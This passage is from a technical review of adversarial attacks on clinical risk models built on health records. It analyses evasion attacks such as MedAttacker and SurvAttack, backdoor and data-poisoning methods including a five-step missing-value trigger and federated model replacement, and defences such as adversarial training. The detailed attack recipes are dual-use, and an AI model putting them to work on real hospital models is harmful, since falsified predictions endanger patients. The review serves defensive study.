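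Sun and colleagues wanted to tell clinicians which measurements to check carefully. The missing constraints matter less for that purpose, because typing errors can also produce values that break chemical equations. For deliberate attacks, though, the "more than half" figure applies to someone who can edit the model's input grid directly, such as a vendor or an intruder in the software that feeds the model.

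### Choosing visits and codes

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, the first attack on coded histories. LAVA targets models with attention, a mechanism that gives each part of the history a weight in the prediction. It chooses which code to change, and in which visit, by combining those weights with a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each code affects the output. The attack is designed to make few changes and avoid detection.

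LAVA lowered the target models' area under the precision–recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This measure averages the share of correct alerts over all alert thresholds. A model that ranked patients at random would score about the share of patients with the outcome, so the attacked models may have been no better than chance.

LAVA needs access to the model's internals, but the attack that Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) developed in *MedAttacker* needs only predicted scores. They tested it on insurance claims histories, using models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. The average patient had about 40 visits with four or five diagnosis codes each.

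MedAttacker starts by measuring how much each visit and each code matters. If F is the model's score, V is the full history and vₜ is visit t, then

- contribution of visit t = F(v₁, …, vₜ) − F(v₁, …, vₜ₋₁)
- saliency of code c = F(V) − F(V without c)

The attack converts these numbers into probabilities, which it uses to draw a visit and then a code within that visit. It tries up to ten replacements from the same clinical category and keeps the one that changes the score most. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to draw positions where earlier replacements had a large effect. Drawing at random helps it find combinations that a search that always takes the best-looking next step would miss.

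In the main test, MedAttacker could access 20 visits per patient and replace five codes, about 3% of the history. Measuring those visits and their codes takes roughly 100 queries before the first replacement, so a clerk could not run the attack by hand. The table compares MedAttacker with random replacements and with PWWS, a text attack that Ye and colleagues adapted by treating codes as words.

| Disease | Model | MedAttacker | PWWS | Random |
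|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | HiTANet | 23.05% | 19.97% | 1.62% |
| Heart failure | Retain | 8.98% | 8.77% | 0.97% |
| Heart failure | SAnD | 3.46% | 2.81% | 0.38% |
| Heart failure | Average | 11.83% | 10.52% | 0.99% |
| Kidney disease | HiTANet | 21.89% | 19.69% | 1.25% |
| Kidney disease | Retain | 8.84% | 9.13% | 0.59% |
| Kidney disease | SAnD | 12.93% | 14.18% | 1.90% |
| Kidney disease | Average | 14.55% | 14.33% | 1.25% |
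| Dementia | HiTANet | 26.83% | 25.09% | 1.68% |
| Dementia | Retain | 14.68% | 14.26% | 1.26% |
| Dementia | SAnD | 4.40% | 5.38% | 0.70% |
| Dementia | Average | 15.30% | 14.91% | 1.21% |

These success rates are percentages of the whole test set, including patients the model had already misclassified, so each one equals the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

MedAttacker succeeded about 12 times as often as random replacement. Random replacement, which amounts to five random coding errors within the right categories, changed only about one prediction in 100, which is fairly reassuring about ordinary mistakes. The reinforcement learning added little. On kidney disease, MedAttacker's average was only 0.22 points above that of PWWS, and PWWS did better in three of the nine pairings of disease and model.

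Access to older visits mattered about as much as the number of edits. Against HiTANet on heart failure, raising the limit on replacements from five to 15 increased the attack's success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at five but letting the attack choose from 40 visits instead of 20 increased it to 31.33%. An insider who can edit only the current month's codes would have far fewer codes to choose from than either version of the attack.

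Ye and colleagues also compared MedAttacker with LAVA on Retain. LAVA did better on heart failure (12.34%) and kidney disease (10.85%) but worse on dementia, with 11.39% against MedAttacker's 14.68%. They suggest that the small dementia dataset made LAVA's gradients inaccurate, but gradients describe the trained model exactly, however little data it was trained on. Gradients are still a poor guide to codes, because they predict the effect of small changes, which codes don't allow. At a minimum, LAVA missed some adversarial examples on dementia despite its greater access to the model.

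### Whether Transformers resist better

Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from Transformers, which process all visits in parallel and use attention to relate them. Their evidence is that MedAttacker fooled SAnD, a Transformer, on fewer than 5% of heart failure and dementia patients, but did better against Retain, a recurrent network that reads visits one after another. They argue that errors build up from visit to visit in a recurrent network but not in a Transformer.

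The kidney disease results contradict the idea that parallel processing protects a model, since that protection should appear for all three diseases. For kidney disease, MedAttacker fooled SAnD on 12.93% of patients and Retain on only 8.84%, and PWWS also fooled SAnD more often than Retain. HiTANet also encodes visits with a Transformer, yet it was the easiest of the three models to fool.

Random replacement fooled SAnD less often than Retain on heart failure and dementia but three times as often on kidney disease, the same pattern as the deliberate attacks. A simpler explanation may therefore be that SAnD's kidney disease version had more patients with scores near its threshold. Across all three diseases, MedAttacker fooled SAnD on 7% of patients and Retain on 11%, but comparing one Transformer with one recurrent network is not enough to justify choosing a model by its architecture.

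### Keeping a replacement code believable

MedAttacker's main safeguard is the category rule. In Ye and colleagues' example, three replacements lowered a patient's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33:

- alcohol abuse became alcohol dependence in remission
- low back pain became a neck disorder
- chronic airway obstruction became another form of chronic bronchitis

Two coders might disagree about the third pair because its codes are so close, but the first pair has one code for a current problem and one for a past problem. The record also becomes inconsistent over time, since the patient is in remission at the second visit but still has the original code for alcohol abuse at the third and fourth. A category rule can't detect this inconsistency because it checks one code at a time.

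*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter method based on an ontology, a hierarchy that groups related codes under broader ones. For each code in the record, the attack considers its siblings, the other codes under the same parent. Siblings can still be incompatible. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes almost never occur in the same patient, and a broken hip can't be both open and closed.

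The attack therefore keeps a sibling s of an existing code c only if the two often occur together:

Pr(s | c) > 0.75

This rule suits additions better than replacements. If most patients with c also have s, then adding s to a record that contains c gives a common combination. But the rule doesn't show that s can replace c, and a record with s but not c may be unusual. In one example, SurvAttack replaced a barbiturate with a benzodiazepine. Both are sedatives, but a pharmacist would be unlikely to confuse them.

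### Attacking the order of patients

SurvAttack targets survival models, which predict the time until an event. The event here is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A hospital could use such predictions to decide which patients to see first. The data cover 77,809 patients, 84% of whom are censored, meaning their records end without a kidney injury.

The usual measure of a survival model is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order:

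C = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / comparable pairs

Suppose patient A has a kidney injury on day 2 and patient B on day 6, while patient C goes home on day 4 without one. A should come before both B and C. The correct order of B and C is unknown, because C might have had an injury on day 5, so that pair doesn't count. If the model predicts 3 days for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, both comparable pairs are in order and the index is 1. If an attack raises A's prediction to 6 days, only A and C are still in order and the index falls to 0.5. At 8 days, neither pair is in order and the index is 0. Random ordering gives about 0.5.

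For each possible edit to a record, SurvAttack calculates

h = ΔF · e^(λ·S)

ΔF is the change in predicted time, S is the similarity between the edited and original records, and λ here is the weight given to similarity. The attack makes the best-scoring edits first and keeps each one that moves the prediction in the right direction. It stops when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity falls below 0.90.

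The targets depend on what happened to the patients. The attack first lowers the predicted times of censored patients, so that people without a kidney injury look urgent. It then raises the predicted times of patients who did have one above those of the censored group and tries to reverse their order. (The paper describes working through them from the shortest true time to the longest, which would put them in the correct order, so the software presumably goes the other way.)

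Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked four survival models on 3,549 test patients, 565 of whom had a kidney injury.

| Model | All patients, before | All patients, after | Injured patients only, before | Injured patients only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.084 | 0.549 | 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.550 | 0.413 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.060 | 0.517 | 0.393 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.064 | 0.559 | 0.481 |

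The published columns for N-MTLR and DeepHit seem to be mislabeled, so the table above reorders them to match the 56-point fall the paper reports for N-MTLR.

CoxCC's fall from 0.71 to 0.08 means the model put almost every comparable pair in the wrong order. When all the patients had a known injury time, it fell only from 0.55 to 0.46. The difference comes from the mix of pairs. With 565 injured and 2,984 censored patients, up to 91% of comparable pairs contain one of each. SurvAttack was very good at making patients without an injury look more urgent than patients with one, but much worse at reversing the order of injured patients, whom the models could barely rank even before the attack.

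### Why SurvAttack looks stronger than MedAttacker

Much of the apparent difference in severity between a fall in concordance from 0.71 to 0.08 and MedAttacker's 11.83% success rate comes from how the two studies set up and score their attacks. A MedAttacker attack succeeds only if it moves a patient's score across the threshold, so lowering a score from 0.90 to 0.55 counts as a failure. Concordance reflects any score change that alters a patient's rank relative to others. If Ye and colleagues had reported AUROC with every patient attacked, it would probably have fallen by much more than their success rates suggest.

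Concordance falls this far only if an attacker alters a large share of the records. In a test set of 3,549 patients, one patient belongs to at most 0.2% of the comparable pairs, so altering that patient's record alone could lower the index by about 0.002. Altering only the records of the 565 injured patients lowered CoxCC's index to 0.149, and altering only those of the censored patients lowered it to 0.310. An intruder who controlled a hospital's data feed might be able to change that many records, but a nurse or a coder could not.

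The attacker also needs to know who will have a kidney injury, and roughly when. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest the attacker could learn this from doctors' early judgements or an accurate earlier prediction. These sources would give at best a rough ranking of patients by when the injury occurs, but the experiment used the true ranking. MedAttacker doesn't need a ranking, because switching a prediction requires only the model's current output.

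SurvAttack also makes many more edits than MedAttacker, which replaces at most five codes out of about 160 to 190. SurvAttack has no fixed limit and can add and remove codes as well as replace them. In the paper's case study, it changed 11 of a patient's 44 codes, adding five, replacing four and removing two. This shortened the predicted time from 6.03 to 4.32, further from the true time of 6.86. The similarity score was still 0.96, above the minimum of 0.90.

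That example makes the similarity score look lenient. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, and the score measures the angle between the two lists. This is sensible, since one important code can matter more than five trivial ones, which a simple count ignores. But a score of 0.96 is hard to interpret without knowing how pairs of unrelated patients score. If they often score above 0.90, the limit excludes almost nothing. Asking clinicians to compare some original and altered records would be a more direct test.

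The search method explains less of the gap. An adapted version of PWWS lowered CoxCC's concordance to 0.098, close to SurvAttack's 0.084, while random edits lowered it only to 0.641.

### When the added code is a heart attack

SurvAttack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks. Other acute ischaemic heart disease was second, at 9.5%. Acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was fifth, at 5.5%.

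Adding a heart attack to a patient's history is unlikely to preserve its clinical meaning. A heart attack changes which drugs a patient takes and whether surgeons will operate. A doctor reading the chart would expect to find blood tests for heart damage, an ECG and a hospital admission. The code may be close to the patient's other heart codes in the ontology, but that doesn't make a heart attack a minor change to the patient's health.

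Adding a false heart attack to a patient's history also works for a medically sound reason. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite evidence that people who have a heart attack are 2.6 times as likely to develop acute kidney injury. Because 84% of the test patients were censored, most of the adversarial edits aimed to make a patient look more urgent, and a false heart attack is an obvious way to do that. As with the falsified creatinine result in the worked example, the model's prediction is reasonable given the false entry, and training the model to ignore heart attacks would make it less accurate.

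The co-occurrence rule should have blocked many of these additions. If more than 75% of patients with code c also have a heart attack code, fewer than 25% of them lack one and could have it added. If every added heart attack qualified through the same code, additions in 12.4% of attacks would require about half of all patients to have that code and at least 37% of all patients to already have a heart attack in their records. These percentages could be lower if additions qualified through several different codes. But acute myocarditis is rare, and it is difficult to see which common code could justify adding it in 5.5% of attacks. The software may apply the rule more loosely than the paper describes.

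As in Sun and colleagues' hourly data, the most recent entries were edited most. SurvAttack made 63% of its additions and about half of its removals and replacements in the last of five visits. This may be partly because of how many codes that visit contains. In the case study, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes (77%) but only seven of the 11 edits (64%), so the attack did not target it disproportionately. Even so, current staff can change recent entries most easily.

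### Graph transformers and newer models

The codes in a visit are related, since a diagnosis leads to a treatment and a treatment to a laboratory test. *Learning the Graphical Structure of Electronic Health Records with Graph Convolutional Transformer* (2019) introduced the graph convolutional transformer, which is designed to learn these links instead of treating a visit as an unordered list. The paper's tests included predicting death and readmission on eICU.

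Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, describes an attack on such a model trained on MIMIC-III and eICU. Accuracy fell from 86% to about 57%, and AUROC from 0.86 to 0.51. The attack used the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which repeatedly changes the inputs with the most influence on the output.

These figures are second-hand and hard to interpret, because Censinet doesn't give the size of the changes or say whether the altered codes formed a possible record. It introduces the result as an example of black-box testing with clinically plausible edits, but both methods need the model's gradients, and neither produces plausible records by default. An AUROC of 0.51 means that the model ranked patients no better than chance. That is a severe failure, though a stronger attack could have reversed the ranking and pushed the AUROC towards 0, as SurvAttack did with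 concordance.

Later research suggests that these older methods may have missed weaknesses specific to graph transformers. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025) describes the robustness of these models as unexplored and develops the first attacks designed around how they work, covering five designs. The attacks alter the links in a graph. If a clinical model infers these links from the codes in a patient's record, an attacker can't edit them directly and would have to search for codes that produce the wrong links.

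Researchers have paid less attention to attacks on newer patient-history models. The models that MedAttacker and SurvAttack targeted all date from 2020 or earlier. One successor, GT-BEHRT, combines links between codes within each visit with a Transformer that reads the whole history. Its developers tested it on intensive-care outcomes in MIMIC-IV and on heart failure in All of Us, a large US research programme. *A Critical Appraisal of GT-BEHRT* (Tadigotla, 2026) examines whether the model's reported gains would matter in practice but includes no attack on it, and nobody else seems to have published one.

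More recent tests on clinical time series include the ROAST study's tests of glucose and sepsis models, covered in the section on defences. For coded histories, MedAttacker with five replacements is still the closest published test to what an insider could do, though even this test assumes about 100 queries and access to 20 past visits.

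## Attacks through the training data

Unlike evasion, poisoning happens before the model is in use, and its effects last until someone retrains the model on clean data. An attacker may want the model to be worse for everyone (untargeted poisoning) or wrong about one chosen patient (targeted poisoning). Researchers call the pattern that activates a backdoor its trigger. If T(x) is record x with the trigger added, t is the output the attacker wants and f is the model that clean data would have produced, the backdoored model f′ should satisfy

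f′(x) ≈ f(x) and f′(T(x)) = t

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access needed | Effect on ordinary performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | When the patient is scored | The patient's record, and usually the model's outputs or parameters | None |
| Untargeted poisoning | Before training | Many training records | Accuracy falls |
| Targeted poisoning | Before training | A few training records, and the chosen patient's values | Almost none |
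| Backdoor | Before training and again at scoring | Some training records, then the patient's record | Almost none |

*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) points out that a backdoor needs little computing power at the moment of use, because the attacker has already chosen the trigger. An evasion attack usually needs a new search for each patient. However, a backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the patient's record. Testing the finished model on held-out patients won't reveal the backdoor, because none of those patients carries the trigger.

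### Routes into clinical training data

Anyone who enters patient data can poison a few records, but the analyst who prepares the training table can change hundreds of rows and their outcomes with one script. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a January 2026 analysis by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), also describes a scenario in which an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms. They estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but rate their confidence in this scenario as low.

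Pooling data from several hospitals makes poisoned records harder to notice. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples, 250 poisoned records from one of 50 hospitals make up 0.025% of a million pooled records but 1.25% of that hospital's 20,000. Checking each hospital's data before pooling therefore has a better chance of finding them.

In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and send only changes to a shared model's parameters, which a server averages. If w is the current model and wᵢ is hospital i's version, the simplest rule for n equal hospitals is

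w_new = w + (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w)

Suppose a server updates the shared model w by averaging the changes sent by n hospitals. A malicious hospital that wants the model to become w* can send n(w* − w), and the result will be close to w* if the honest changes are small. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes this attack but considers backdoors harder to plant in federated training than in central training, because the attacker may not know how the server combines updates or which hospitals it will select in each round. With 50 hospitals, the malicious change is also 50 times as large as the shift it produces, so a server that checks individual updates can easily spot it.

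If a vendor retrains a model on one hospital's poisoned records, it may spread the damage to every customer that receives the model. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that one compromised foundation model could affect 50 to 200 institutions, but their estimate is for image and language models. TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, is trained on synthetic tables, so its training data contain no patient records to poison.

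### A trigger made of missing values

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) hid a trigger in the pattern of missing measurements. Using MIMIC-III, they attacked models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data.

The software first turns each stay into a grid of 48 hours by 17 variables, keeping the latest reading in each hour. It fills an empty cell with the patient's previous value or, if there is none, a default such as 59 for diastolic pressure. It also produces a mask, a second grid of the same size with 1 for each measured cell and 0 for each filled-in one. The model receives both grids. The attack has five steps:

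1. Choose one mask as the trigger.
2. In some training records, delete measurements where the trigger has a 0, and enter the filled-in value as a real measurement where it has a 1.
3. Reverse those patients' outcomes.
4. Convert the grids back into ordinary time-stamped records, so that the victim's own software recreates the trigger.
5. Later, impose the same pattern on the record of a patient whose prediction should change.

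About 57% of cells in this data are empty. A mask that marks the same share of cells as empty at random looks unrealistic, because real gaps follow ward routines. Joe and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses real masks into a few numbers and rebuilds them. When given random numbers instead, it produces new masks with realistic gaps.

They tested a regression model, a simple neural network and two recurrent networks. The attack success rate is the share of records containing the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. It reached 98% for the regression model with only 0.4% of the training records poisoned, which would be 60 patients in a training set of 15,000.

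With 2% of the training data poisoned, the area under the precision–recall curve fell by up to 0.45, to below the 0.115 expected from random guessing. That drop reflects an attack on many patients at once. In the false-alarm test, for example, every survivor in the test set carried the trigger. The attack's success rate is a better measure of the risk to a single patient.

On unaltered records, the same area fell by 0.01 on average, and the calibration curves moved by at most 0.04. However, performance fell noticeably when Joe and colleagues poisoned 5% of the records to try to hide deaths. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so if the 5% is a share of all training records, the attack relabelled more than a third of the deaths.

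A model can be accurate for ordinary patients and still respond to the trigger. Suppose each of the 816 mask cells adds 0.01 to the log-odds of death if it matches the trigger and subtracts 0.01 if it doesn't. The full trigger adds 8.16, enough to raise the worked patient's risk from 21.8% to 99.9%. For a patient whose cells match at random, the additions and subtractions mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.3.

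Joe and colleagues also tried to restrict the backdoor to patients over 80 kg. When they poisoned only heavier patients' records, the model responded to the trigger in lighter patients too. They had to add the trigger to 2.5% of the lighter patients' records, keeping the correct outcomes, so that the model could learn the difference.

### Comparison with the earlier trigger in the values

The 2021 attack altered the measurements. For each variable, Joe and colleagues estimated how its 48 hourly values vary together (the covariance matrix C), drew a random 48-hour curve v with the same kind of variation, and added it to the patient's values x:

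x′ = x + (2/d) · v, where d = √(vᵀC⁻¹v)

This makes the trigger match how each variable normally changes over time. It barely changes a patient's height from hour to hour but lets blood pressure drift. The scaling keeps the change to a distance of 2, compared with an average of 6.9 for random noise over 48 values. With up to 5% of records poisoned, the attack succeeded on about 97% of records on average.

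The earlier attack needed 3% poisoned records to reach 98%, which the missing-value trigger reached with 0.4% on the regression model. The earlier attack left empty cells empty, so the model received a different fragment of the trigger from each patient. The missing-value trigger is easier to learn because it is the same in every poisoned record. But it may work poorly on a model that doesn't receive a mask, whereas the earlier attack needs only the values.

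### How well the missing-value trigger hides

To test whether an inspector would notice the trigger, Joe and colleagues compared 100 real masks with 100 generated ones. They set a threshold at the median similarity between pairs of real masks, so half of those pairs exceeded it. Of the pairs with one real and one generated mask, 45% exceeded it. Generated masks were therefore about as similar to real masks as real masks were to each other.

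This shows that a single poisoned record can pass inspection, but not that 60 of them can. Each run seems to have used one mask for all its poisoned records. The masks of two real patients would rarely match in all 816 cells, so a search for identical masks would probably find the whole group. An attacker could vary a few cells in each copy, but might then need more copies. The reversed outcomes could also expose the attack, because a hospital can check a death against other records.

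### Why absent tests are informative

Clinicians order tests for reasons, so the absence of a test gives information about the patient. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in severely poor health had five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. Routine blood samples are taken in the early morning, so a test at another hour often means that a clinician was worried about the patient.

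A model that uses these patterns is more accurate, but it also lets an attacker exploit an input that ordinary data checks ignore. A range check is unlikely to detect the missing-value attack because each false measurement is the patient's own previous value or a standard default. A check on which tests appear together would be more useful. In the cancer data collected for *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026), creatinine, potassium and sodium were available at 84% to 86% of time points, and differential blood counts at only about 12%. A record with many sodium results but hardly any potassium results would therefore look odd.

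A model may still be vulnerable to the missing-value trigger without a mask as input. Lübberstedt and colleagues' model receives values and age, and a separate network fills in missing values, but the filled-in values can still reveal where the gaps were. Boosted trees can use missing values directly, without a mask. Nobody seems to have tested the trigger on either design.

### The access a backdoor requires

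An analyst who prepares the training data can easily poison 60 records, but using the trigger on a live patient is much harder. If the patient's record and the trigger are each missing 57% of their cells, and the gaps are independent, about 400 of the 816 cells (49%) will be filled in one and empty in the other. Real patterns of missing data resemble each other, so the true number is probably lower, but a nurse still couldn't add and delete that many readings unnoticed.

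The realistic attacker controls the software between the record and the model. This attacker, like a vendor, could usually change the score directly, so a backdoor mainly helps someone who wants the model to look normal when others examine it. A trigger made of one or two unusual test orders would be far more practical for a clinician, but Joe and colleagues tested only whole masks.

Joe and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could publish a poisoned dataset for others to use. That seems more likely for an obscure dataset than for MIMIC, which researchers usually get from its official source.

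### Newer experiments on tables

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors using both numerical and categorical fields. They designed the trigger on TabNet, a neural network, and used it to poison the training data of XGBoost. With 1% of records poisoned, the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered records across five datasets. None of the datasets came from health care, but the result matters for hospitals because XGBoost is often used on clinical data. The attack keeps every altered value within the range seen in the data, so a range check wouldn't catch it.

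*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested a simpler attack on the table of past cases that a tabular foundation model takes as input. The attacker replaces one to five rows with exact copies of the target's row, labelled with the wrong outcome. The success rate counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Data | Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
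|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin breast cancer | TabPFN-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | TabICLv2 | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Mammography | TabPFN-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 84% |
| Mammography | TabICLv2 | 20% | 63% | 86% |

The mammography figures are lower partly because some target rows already had correctly labeled duplicates, up to 708 for one row. Across all 30 datasets, one copy changed 65% of TabPFN's predictions and 53% of TabICL's, but the average AUROC on other rows changed by at most 0.001. For models trained on the same poisoned tables, the share of predictions changed ranged from 98.7% for a random forest to 1.8% for logistic regression, in which a single row barely shifts the weights. The share for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, was 52%.

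The attacker must know the patient's values in advance and insert a fictitious past case into the hospital's table. If the hospital fixes the table once, the attacker must insert the case before most target patients arrive. If the table updates continuously, a false row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. A continuously updated table is therefore much more exposed than a model that the hospital retrains once a year.

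There is less evidence on federated training with clinical tables. In *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026) ran five poisoning attacks on models trained on breast cancer data. They found that screening updates and limiting the influence of outliers kept the shared model stable. On medical images, *Secure yet fragile* reports backdoor success rates of up to 100% with simple averaging, but 0% with another federated method on one dataset.

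### The JMIR analysis

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data, and that a larger dataset therefore gives no protection.

The paper's table of experimental evidence covers language models, image models and reinforcement-learning agents, but no model trained on tabular patient records. Even the federated example is a language model. The paper attributes the result to repeated exposure: over three to five passes through data with 250 poisoned samples, a network has 750 to 1,250 exposures to poisoned samples in total. This explanation doesn't carry over neatly to boosted trees, which don't learn by making repeated small updates to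 a fixed set of parameters.

The claim could still be true for tables. Clean patient records almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of them gives the model little evidence against the backdoor. But the tabular experiments don't settle the question. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned at least 1% of every dataset, or about 110 rows of their smallest and 110,000 of their largest. Joe and colleagues may have needed only about 60 records, but they tested only one dataset at one size.

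The analysis also presents eight hypothetical attacks. The two closest to clinical prediction models concern organ allocation and intensive-care triage in a crisis, and Abtahi and colleagues give both a low confidence rating. They based their estimates that detection would take months or years on expert judgement rather than measurement.

In the organ scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical transplant records to favour certain centres or groups. The German transplant staff instead falsified current patients' records, which moved those patients up the list at once. Someone who poisons old records has to wait for the model to be retrained and can't be sure which patients will benefit.

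## Defences, their costs and what regulators require

Most published defences either change the model's training or screen the records it receives. Hospitals can also control who can add or change those records. Such controls are often cheaper, but researchers have measured their effect less often.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. Mądry and colleagues wrote it in 2017 as a min-max problem:

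min over θ of E[ max over x′ within the budget of J(θ, x′, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the altered record x′ that raises the model's loss J the most. In the outer minimum, the developer picks the parameters θ that keep these worst losses low on average (E). In practice, the developer runs an attack on each batch of training records, then updates the model on the altered records with their original labels. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to every update, so training takes several times as long.

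A logistic regression needs no search. If y is +1 or −1, s is the log-odds and every field can move by up to ε, the worst loss is

log(1 + exp(−y·s + ε·Σ|wᵢ|))

Large weights wᵢ increase this loss, so training shrinks them. A model with smaller weights reacts less to every entry, true or false. If the developer in the worked example halved the weight on systolic pressure and changed nothing else, the patient's predicted risk would fall from 21.8% to 18.5%, and the alert would turn off without any attack. Retraining would normally shift some weight to other fields, but they may not carry the same information.

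Shrinking the weights can also improve ordinary accuracy, because it stops a model from fitting noise. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, trained logistic regressions to predict death in hospital from 714 summary statistics per patient in MIMIC-III. They grouped patients by age or sex, and adversarial training raised AUROC in almost every combination of training and test group. But they had removed the usual penalty on large weights to keep the experiment simple, so adversarial training may only have replaced that penalty. They also reported the best of several adversarial settings, which favours adversarial training.

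### What it achieves on intensive-care data

Simonetto and colleagues compared training methods on WiDS, the intensive-care dataset, using the same combined attack (CAA) as in the tests on undefended models. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity and the test set's 9% death rate.

| Network | Training | Deaths detected, unaltered records | Deaths detected under attack | Share of detected deaths hidden | Patients flagged, unaltered records |
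|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Standard | 75.5% | 45.9% | 39% | 24% |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 77.3% | 65.1% | 16% | 25% |
| RLN | Standard | 77.5% | 60.9% | 21% | 25% |
| RLN | Adversarial | 78.0% | 66.6% | 15% | 26% |
| VIME | Standard | 72.3% | 50.3% | 30% | 22% |
| VIME | Adversarial | 72.1% | 52.1% | 28% | 22% |
| STG | Standard | 77.6% | 63.8% | 18% | 27% |
| STG | Adversarial | 62.6% | 45.2% | 28% | 15% |
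| TabNet | Standard | 79.7% | 5.3% | 93% | 28% |
| TabNet | Adversarial | 98.4% | 58.4% | 41% | 98% |

TabTransformer became much more robust, while its AUROC fell only from 0.874 to 0.869 and it flagged about one more patient in every 100. RLN and VIME gained less robustness, with similarly small drawbacks.

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improves robustness in every case, but their figures for STG contradict this. Their summary table gives 50.3% for the undefended STG under attack, which seems to be VIME's figure repeated, while their detailed results give 63.8%. STG's AUROC hardly changed, so adversarial training may have lowered all its risk estimates without damaging its ranking of patients. Since it then flagged far fewer patients, more of the deaths it detected probably had scores close to the threshold. Resetting the threshold to flag 27% of patients again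 would show whether the network really became easier to attack.

TabNet made the opposite error, predicting death for 98% of patients. Ten of the 70 WiDS models in the benchmark have a robust accuracy of 100% because they predict death for everyone or nearly everyone. Editing a patient's record cannot change the prediction of a model that ignores the record. Robust accuracy therefore means little without the model's precision or the share of patients it flags.

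Adding artificial patients to the training data sometimes helped. The benchmark matches each batch of real records with an equal number from a generative model, then attacks half of the real records and half of the artificial ones. With the TVAE generator, the adversarially trained RLN detected 77.5% of deaths on unaltered records and 71.1% under attack, so the attack hid only 8% of the deaths the model had detected. This model flagged 29% of patients, compared with 25% for the standard RLN.

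For 1,000 patients, 90 of whom die, that means about 40 more alerts, and if nobody attacks, the model detects no more deaths. If somebody attacked the records of all 90, the model would detect about 64 deaths instead of 55. Whether that is worth 40 extra alerts depends on how likely an attack is. The benchmark included only neural networks, so it doesn't show what a hospital using boosted trees would gain or lose.

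### Hardening the table of past patients

A developer can harden a tabular foundation model by changing its table of past patients. Djilani and colleagues call this adversarial in-context learning (AICL). It solves a similar min-max problem, but the outer step changes the table instead of the network's parameters.

The method divides the table into five parts. It attacks the records in one part while the model uses the other four as its table, then puts the altered records back with their correct labels. It does this for each part in turn, for up to 20 rounds. Each new attack starts from the original record, so the changes never exceed a distance of 0.3. The final test allows the attacker changes of up to 0.5.

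The table below compares AICL with adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the network's parameters. The defences in these rows used the full CAA attack during training.

| Model | Defence | Deaths detected, unaltered records | Deaths detected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | Fine-tuning | 73.3% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | AICL | 70.7% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | None | 75.5% | 30.5% |
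| TabICL | Fine-tuning | 71.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL | AICL | 76.2% | 54.7% |

AICL roughly halved the share of detected deaths that the attack could hide, from 56% to 27% for TabPFNv2 and from 60% to 28% for TabICL. Ordinary performance fell only slightly, with precision dropping from 35.3% to 34.6% for TabPFNv2 and from 32.2% to 29.4% for TabICL. Hardening with the gradient attack, which takes less compute than full CAA, took 5.6 hours for TabPFNv2 and 2.4 hours for TabICL but gave less protection (42.5% and 50.3% under attack). Even the versions hardened with full CAA detected fewer deaths under attack than the adversarially trained RLN (66.6%).

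Djilani and colleagues also prove that AICL converges, but the proof assumes that each replacement lowers the worst-case loss on average, which is most of what a user would want it to show. They concede that its assumption about the model's smoothness may not always hold.

They suggest that AICL might also help against poisoning, but it could make poisoned rows harder to find. A hardened table contains deliberately altered patient records, so an auditor can no longer check it against the originals. The hospital would need to keep the unaltered table as well and rerun the hardening whenever it added patients.

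### Proving that no adversarial example exists

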